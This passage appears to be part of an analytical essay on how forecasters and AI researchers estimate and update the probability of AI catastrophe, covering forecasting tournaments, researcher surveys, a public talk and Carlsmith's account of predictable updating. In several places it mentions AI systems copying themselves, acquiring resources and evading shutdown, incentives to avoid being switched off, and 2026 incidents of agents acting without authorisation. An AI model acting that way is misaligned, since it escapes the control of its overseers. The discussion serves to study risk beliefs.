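In their example, a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if that happens she would raise her estimate to 28%. Her other conditional estimate then follows, because the two have to average out to 20%:

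(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65 = 0.157.

So if it doesn't happen, she should drop to 15.7%. The next step needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual one for a probability p is

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is one half. The value of the crux is her present uncertainty minus the uncertainty she expects to have afterwards:

H(0.20) − [0.35 × H(0.28) + 0.65 × H(0.157)].

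With logarithms to base 10, that is 0.2173 − 0.2128, or 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth the whole 0.2173, so this crux is worth about 2% of the maximum. It was about as good as the concerned group's better cruxes.

A different measure, the value of discrimination, shows how much the answer to a question would reduce the disagreement between two people. For example, one person might put the risk at 1% and another at 40%, though both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only about how likely that growth is. They are 39 points apart today, but by 2030 they would be less than one point apart whether or not the growth occurred.

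The participants found nothing like that. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, or a group with similar aims, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

The table gives the median forecasts for some of the candidates.

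| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, get resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median tournament superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
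| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a solution in principle to making AI safe | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

The concerned group already half expected the dangerous abilities in the first row, so finding them would not change its median, while several years without them would reassure it slightly. If the abilities were found, the sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%. They said they distrusted theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations, and their forecasts support this. A solution in principle to the problem of making AI safe would nearly eliminate the concerned group's worry but would not change the sceptics' estimate.

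Some of the failure to find better cruxes was unavoidable. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can consistently give at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The sceptics therefore could not expect to change their estimates much. Forecasters also spent only ten minutes on most forecasts, and didn't have to say how they would respond if several surprising things happened together. Rosenberg and colleagues add that the two groups may have pictured different events. On hearing "an AI resisted being shut down", someone who thinks AI is dangerous may imagine a system defying a government, while a sceptic may imagine a laboratory test that met the criteria on a technicality.

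### The next thousand years

Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics' median forecast was 90%, slightly higher than the concerned group's 88%. The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

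This makes the third hypothesis look much better than the second. The institute asked both groups how likely it was that, within a thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the population, or make people so miserable that they rated their lives below 4 out of 10. The median answer was 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics. The concerned group placed most of the risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period.

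The groups agreed partly because the period was longer and partly because the question also covered outcomes much milder than extinction. Many sceptics thought it would be extremely hard to kill everyone, including people in remote places. But that can't be the main disagreement about this century, because the groups also differed widely on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group put the probability at 32%, and the sceptics put it at 1%.

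Several of the sceptics said the risk was too high, and one thought a 1% chance that most of humanity would die warranted the same policies as a 25% chance. Their 0.12% estimate is therefore not proof that careful forecasters think AI is safe. Their 30% estimate is also uncertain, since a thousand-year forecast is nearly all guesswork.

### The first scores

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the results AI models achieved on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

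| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030.

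The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results aren't independent, because language models improving faster than expected explains all four. If they were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1, but the true ratio is probably much closer to the two-to-four range of a single result.

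The experts overestimated progress in other fields. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The experts may have expected technology in general to move fast, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all the questions in their own fields, they were about as accurate as the superforecasters.

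The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust. It divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their views on risks by 2100, including from AI. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero. The scores therefore don't support siding with the sceptics because they forecast better, or with the worried because they anticipated AI's progress.

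In 2022 the two groups often agreed about AI in the next few years while disagreeing about extinction, so scoring their near-term forecasts couldn't do much to separate them. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. Several sceptics in the 2023 project relied on much the same rule, that the world usually changes slowly. It is a good default, but AI is the area where forecasters most clearly expected too little change.

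### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a three-year panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, who answer new questions every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026. It gives no estimate of extinction risk, but it shows which way people's forecasts have shifted.

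One question uses Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Participants forecast the level AI would reach by 2040, and the same people answered again nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. Superforecasters now give AI an 8.5% chance of reaching level 10, and experts give it 11%.

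The two groups also agree on when AI will match skilled professionals. The panel's definition requires AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups think there is an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. (Strictly, these are forecasts of what the panel will later say. The institute had to correct an earlier report, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers found that it had misdescribed a question of this kind.)

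Near-term AI progress may still be faster than the panel expects. METR measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that AI models can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

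This does not mean that forecasters agree about the danger. About 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expect AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. The sceptics of 2023 already thought powerful AI very likely this century, yet they put the chance of extinction at 0.12%. If forecasters now expect such AI sooner, they can no longer argue that it will come too late to matter by 2100, but they can still doubt whether AI systems would want to kill everybody and whether they could.

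### Why so few people moved

Weak engagement probably explains some of what happened in the tournament. It explains much less of the second project, where the sceptics spent eighty hours on the subject and still moved by only 0.02 percentage points. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report raised their median total probability, but only from 0.3% to 1%. More hours would close a gap of this size only if they had a much larger effect than the first eighty.

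Different starting points explain more of the disagreement. In the tournament, people who thought the risk from AI was high also tended to think the risks from engineered diseases and nuclear weapons were high, as one would expect if forecasters differed in how fragile they think the world is. In the second project, the sceptics started from the observation that the world seldom changes quickly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

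People with such different priors can respond to evidence in the same way and seem to drift apart. Suppose both sides see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Someone at 0.1% should go to about 1%, and someone at 25% should go to about 77%, so the gap between them grows from 25 points to 76. If the evidence is equally reassuring instead, they should drop to 0.01% and about 3%, and the gap shrinks to about 3 points. If the two sides don't converge after alarming news, that alone doesn't mean anyone is stubborn.

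But neither group moved much, which different priors alone can't explain. The sceptics heard dozens of hours of argument and treated it as almost worthless evidence, with a likelihood ratio near 1. One of them objected to "risk assessments based on thought experiments not evidence", and a concerned participant, summarising the sceptics, wrote that long chains of reasoning with vague terms are often wrong. This distrust of long arguments is close to Alexander's epistemic learned helplessness. It also fits the pattern of cruxes better than any rival explanation, since the sceptics would respond to a demonstration but not to a theoretical solution. The concerned group's lack of movement is easier to explain, because most of them had known the sceptics' objections for years.

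Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, give a less flattering account of the tournament. They think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would never face an embarrassing result. In support, they point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

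The first finding is weak evidence, because someone who sincerely believes that AI becomes deadly only once it surpasses humans will also make ordinary forecasts for the next two years and frightening ones for 2100. The second is stronger evidence, because people who have listened carefully to their opponents should know roughly what those opponents think. But it applies to the tournament, whereas participants in the later project could describe each other's arguments well.

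Group loyalty is the hardest explanation to assess. One tournament participant blamed strong team identities for "tribal stubbornness" on both sides. The groups did come from different circles, as 42% of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the 2023 project, the most informative question for each group about 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if superforecasters became worried, but would ignore it if leading AI safety researchers changed their minds. The concerned group would lower its estimate from 25% to 6% if those researchers became much less worried.

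That could be loyalty or sensible deference. If people whose judgement you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably learned something important, and Rosenberg and colleagues think deference is the more likely explanation. An experiment could separate the two by showing participants the same new argument attributed to different people, but neither project did this.

Changing sides is also uncommon in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% said that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, whereas the forecasters had only each other's arguments about a question that nobody can settle before 2100.

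## What has changed researchers' and audiences' minds

The Forecasting Research Institute chose the participants in its 2023 project because they already held opposing views on AI risk and could defend them. Most AI researchers have thought about the subject much less, so arguments and events might change their views more.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents from two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey. The group wrote to researchers from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part, 15% of those it reached.

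For one question, respondents were to assume that somebody eventually builds "high-level machine intelligence", AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three questions about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

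| Question | Mean, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, if such AI exists | 14% | 5% | 9% | 5% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% | 10% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 14.4% | 5% |

The median answer to the first question was also 5% in 2016.

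In the 14 months between the second and third surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and many researchers signed public letters about the danger. The year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047, after moving by only one year between 2016 and 2022. But their estimates of the risk didn't rise, and on the first question the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

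This isn't necessarily inconsistent. The first question assumes that the AI exists, so expecting it sooner should change people's answers only if they think that leaves too little time to prepare. The 2022 figures for the second and third questions also come from only about 150 people each, so the surveys could have missed a real rise of three or four points.

The mean is higher than the median because a minority give very high estimates. Ten researchers who answer 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70% have a median of 5% and a mean of about 16%, much like the real respondents. If the three highest estimates each rose by 20 points, the mean would rise to 22% and the median would stay at 5%. People also tend to give round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10%. The means therefore show change better here, and they barely moved on two questions and fell on the other.

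People with different aims can quote the same survey. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a worldwide halt, cites the 38% of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, but a sceptic could cite the 62% who gave it less.

AI Impacts also asked about particular arguments. One is that once AI does nearly all research, a feedback loop will make progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent in all three surveys gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Another, from Stuart Russell, is that advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents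 in general didn't consider it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

Researchers' survey answers also suggest that they doubt the premise that AI systems will seek power. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits that some leading AI systems might have by 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only one that the median respondent gave less than an even chance, while 82% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals.

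AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but in October 2025 its results were still "coming soon".

### Wording and missing answers

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the second includes the first. Yet researchers asked the narrower question gave a median of 10%, while those asked the broader one gave 5%. The means differ by about three points, and with samples of this size, chance would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. This looks like the effect that Tversky and Koehler found with causes of death. If one survey had asked the broader question and the next had asked the narrower one, the median would have doubled even if researchers' views hadn't changed.

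Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks such questions encourage the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If many sceptics did the same, the published numbers are too high.

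In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, gives reasons to doubt that this matters much. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of those who declined did so because of their opinions. Even if all of them would have answered zero, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is still 5%, provided that the poll is right and the others who declined resemble the participants. A much larger boycott would change the result, and the survey can't rule one out.

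Other surveys have found much less or much more concern, mostly because they measured something else. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from Responsible AI UK, reports a survey in which researchers described their worries in their own words, and only 3% were most worried about extinction. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance can still worry most about misinformation, because she is certain it will happen. By contrast, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They thought that if business continued as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But the study's examples of a catastrophe included a loss of $100 billion, which is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

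### Familiarity and concern

One explanation for low estimates of existential risk is that many researchers have never encountered the arguments for it. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. Those who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned.

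This could mean that learning the arguments makes people worry, or that people who already worry are more likely to learn them. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried from the start, and half of them read about AI safety, as do a tenth of the other 800. Then 56% of the 180 who read about it are worried, compared with 12% of the rest, even though nobody has changed their mind.

The AI Impacts survey shows a much weaker connection. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5%, the same as respondents overall. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher estimates. The two surveys measured different things, though, since a researcher can think a good deal about such machines without ever hearing of instrumental convergence.

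Interviews come closer to showing persuasion, because the interviewer presents the argument and can ask what effect it had. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all selected from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates asked what they thought of two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

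The researchers were split on both arguments. Some thought that developers would solve these problems in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch dangerous systems before release. Others pointed out that people's goals also conflict, and that society copes. About a fifth thought that humanity would never build AI as capable as people, so they saw the arguments as being about something that would never exist.

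Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That is much more change than the forecasters showed. But "a lasting effect" could be in either direction and of any size, and people may overstate how much a conversation mattered when an interviewer asks. During the interviews, 58 people were asked whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 (41%) said yes. The interviewer tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have done so. If none of the people who weren't asked had changed their minds, the share among all interviewees would be 25%.

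Some of the researchers who had no interest in working on the problem said they would need to see examples of it in existing systems. The sceptical superforecasters asked for the same thing a year later.

### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how an audience answered the same question before and after hearing the case for doom in March 2026. Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report and later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models learn from human writing and might therefore be better at understanding human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

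About 180 people came, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similar if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimates, 6 lowering them and 54 leaving them unchanged.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in points |
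|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One person had heard nothing about them before.)

The median rose by much more than the mean, from 50% to 70%, but people chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only stay the same or move by a whole range. The change in the mean is what a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 would produce in someone who started at 50.5%. That is a small effect for an hour with a speaker who thinks disaster is almost certain.

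The effect is also larger than the one the sceptical superforecasters showed after 80 hours. The pattern in the table makes sense, because newcomers had the most to learn and people who already knew the arguments had taken them into account. Before the event, familiarity had no significant relation to how worried people were. Afterwards the least familiar were the most worried, so the differences at this event can't come entirely from worried people having read more.

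None of the ten self-described experts moved up and two moved down, but ten people are too few to support a strong conclusion. If each had the same 22% chance of moving up as the people who knew a great deal, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of them did. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have found the counterarguments more convincing, but they call the result tentative.

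They also list more general problems. People who go to a lecture based on a book with that title are unusual. In this audience, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Some of the audience may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. People rated their familiarity only after the event, when those who had just changed their minds may have been readier to say they had known little.

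The speaker co-wrote the paper and had an interest in finding that his talk worked. The calculations are easy to check, and the paper states its limits openly, but nobody surveyed the audience again months later or gave a similar audience an equally good talk on why AI is safe. If such a talk had moved newcomers down by 12 points, the original result would mainly show that newcomers adopt the view of the last speaker they heard.

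### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio began voicing worries about AI in public in 2023, but LeCun did not.

Hinton told the *New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so. He had also come to think that digital systems might learn better than brains, because many copies of a model can share what each one has learned. Bengio has said he knew the arguments about losing control of AI long before 2023 but didn't take them seriously enough until ChatGPT made him think human-level AI might be close. That year he spoke of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic".

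The argument alone did little to change Bengio's mind for years, and then ChatGPT changed it considerably. ChatGPT was direct evidence about only one part of the argument, whether and how soon people will build very powerful AI. It was much weaker evidence about what goals such systems would have or whether people could control them. Bengio must already have given the rest of the argument some weight, or news about this one part could hardly have alarmed him.

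How much a demonstration changes someone's mind depends on what they think intelligence requires. LeCun watched the same systems improve, but he has argued that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan, and that future systems will want to dominate people only if someone builds that desire into them. For him, a fluent chatbot is little evidence of how close dangerous AI is, so its likelihood ratio is near 1.

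Public lists of p(doom) estimates are a poor record of who changed their mind and by how much. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts LeCun at 0%, Hinton at about 50% and Yudkowsky at almost 100%, using figures collected by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Others report LeCun's figure as below 0.01%. Taken literally, the difference would matter, because no evidence could change an estimate of exactly zero.

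Accounts of people changing their minds are also a biased sample. Newspapers interview famous scientists who become frightened of their own field, but few people hear about researchers who read the arguments in 2023 and carried on with their work.

### The warnings of 2026

Some sceptics in the 2023 project said they distrusted theory but would respond to demonstrations. The 2026 incidents in which AI agents acted without authorisation were demonstrations of a sort, so they were a chance to see whether such events change minds.

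Several insiders spoke out that September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI researching pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before the decade is out. Zeteo reports in *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) that his posts prompted others at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to give their own warnings. A senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

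These statements show a change in what people would say publicly, not necessarily in what they believed. If his colleagues had been softening their words for the press, as Coxon said, outsiders learned something new about opinion inside the companies, but the warnings don't show that recent events changed it. The warnings also came within days of one another, after one widely read resignation, so readers shouldn't count each as separate evidence that opinion had shifted.

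Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety via debate, is more likely to have really changed his mind. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The list used in *The Economics of p(doom)* already put his p(doom) at about 50%. "Meaningful risk" could be higher or lower than that, so the change seems to be in how soon he thinks it could happen. Hinton, Bengio and the respondents to the AI Impacts survey also changed their views most on timing.

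*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey of researchers more widely, in which more than half of respondents favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress.

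The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the large apparent shift may not be real. "Frontier" development is also narrower than AI progress in general, and someone may want to slow it for reasons unrelated to extinction. Even if the shift is real, three years of rapid progress could explain it as well as the incidents could. Separating the two explanations would require asking the same researchers the same question shortly before and after an incident. The sceptical forecasters of 2023 would be good people to ask, because they wrote down in advance how much various events would change their views.

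### Predictable updating

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) asks why people who expect AI to improve become much more worried each time it does. He had seen this in himself. When he first heard about AI risk, at a picnic in 2013, he laughed and mentioned the film *I, Robot*. Later he found the argument strong enough to take seriously and spent years working on it, but it never felt real. Then he tried the new language models of 2022 and 2023 and became more worried, even though they were about as good as he had expected.

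If Carlsmith had known what was coming, he could have worried in advance. A person who trusts herself to respond sensibly to whatever she learns should have a credence today that equals the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each.

Suppose she puts the risk at 5% today and sees an even chance that worrying news will raise her estimate to 15% next year. Her estimate today should equal the average of the two estimates she might hold then. Half of 15% is 7.5%, so the average could be 5% only if she ended up at minus 5% without the news. Her estimate today should therefore be at least 7.5%, and it should be that low only if she would drop to zero without the news. If she would stay at 5%, she should be at 10% now.

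More generally, a person should think there is at most a one in x chance that her credence will ever reach x times its current level. Someone at 5% can give herself at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 10%, and a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%. At Thorstad's 0.00002%, the chance of ever reaching 0.2% can be at most one in 10,000. The rule also applies to someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe. She can give herself at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%, because her doubt would have to grow 100-fold.

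Carlsmith uses GPT-6, which was hypothetical in 2023, to show how people break the rule. Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her overall figure should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But while a scary-smart model is still abstract to her, she may guess that encountering one would put her at 20%, which gives an overall figure of 18%.

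She could lose money this way. Suppose she agrees today that if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. She thinks the ticket would be worth $20 by then, so the deal looks good. When the model arrives and she is at 50%, she has to sell for $30 something she values at $50. (The example needs somebody to be around to collect.)

He thinks his own 5% had this fault. He had given a 65% chance that the powerful systems in his first premise would arrive, so 5% overall implied a risk of only about 8% once they existed. When he imagined facing billions of machines better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. This helped persuade him to raise his estimate soon after he published the report.

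The rule allows a person to predict which way her credence will move, though it is easy to misread as forbidding this. A voter who is 99% sure that her candidate has won expects to be surer after reading the newspaper. She can't move to 100% in advance, because there is a 1% chance that the paper will lower her credence to zero.

Katja Grace suggested a case in which a person should expect to get more worried about something that probably won't happen. A boat is going down a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill everyone aboard. The risk of death is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead says so. Most likely there will be no sign, and the risk will then be 10%. A person who thinks that powerful AI is likely and probably safe is in a similar position. As the years pass without AI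 progress stalling, her estimate of the risk should rise gradually. With the boat's numbers, it should rise from 8% to 10%. If it rises to 50%, she had been underestimating the chance that powerful AI would be catastrophic, or she has learned something else since.

Steady growth in worry can be reasonable, and a reader can check whether her own has grown by a reasonable amount. Researchers who said they would start to worry when other experts did, or when a leading journal published the argument, should have asked how likely that was. If a researcher thinks such a paper has a 10% chance of appearing, and reading it would lead her to give the conclusion a 1% probability, she should already give it at least 0.1%.

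The rule assumes that the later judgement is better. Someone with a fear of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but that is no reason to raise her estimate today. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI, because he will have seen more of it by then. A sceptic could reply that a very lifelike chatbot is the sort of thing that frightens people for bad reasons, and that she would rather keep the estimate she made calmly beforehand. In that case she should decide now which features of a new system would count as evidence and which would only be unsettling.

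The rule also limits how often a credence can swing. Carlsmith's estimate used to move between 1% and 10% with his mood. An estimate of 1% should rise to 10% at most one time in ten, so a person whose estimate rises and falls back every week isn't following the rule. Carlsmith suggests that people may be able to hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that their estimates change with the part they're considering. If so, a person's average estimate over many days probably reflects what she believes better than her estimate on any one day.

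A person who said 0.1% last year and now finds 10% more reasonable has broken the rule if nothing surprising happened in between, but settling on 1% to look consistent would add to the mistake. Carlsmith's advice is to say "oops" and move to the estimate that now seems more reasonable.
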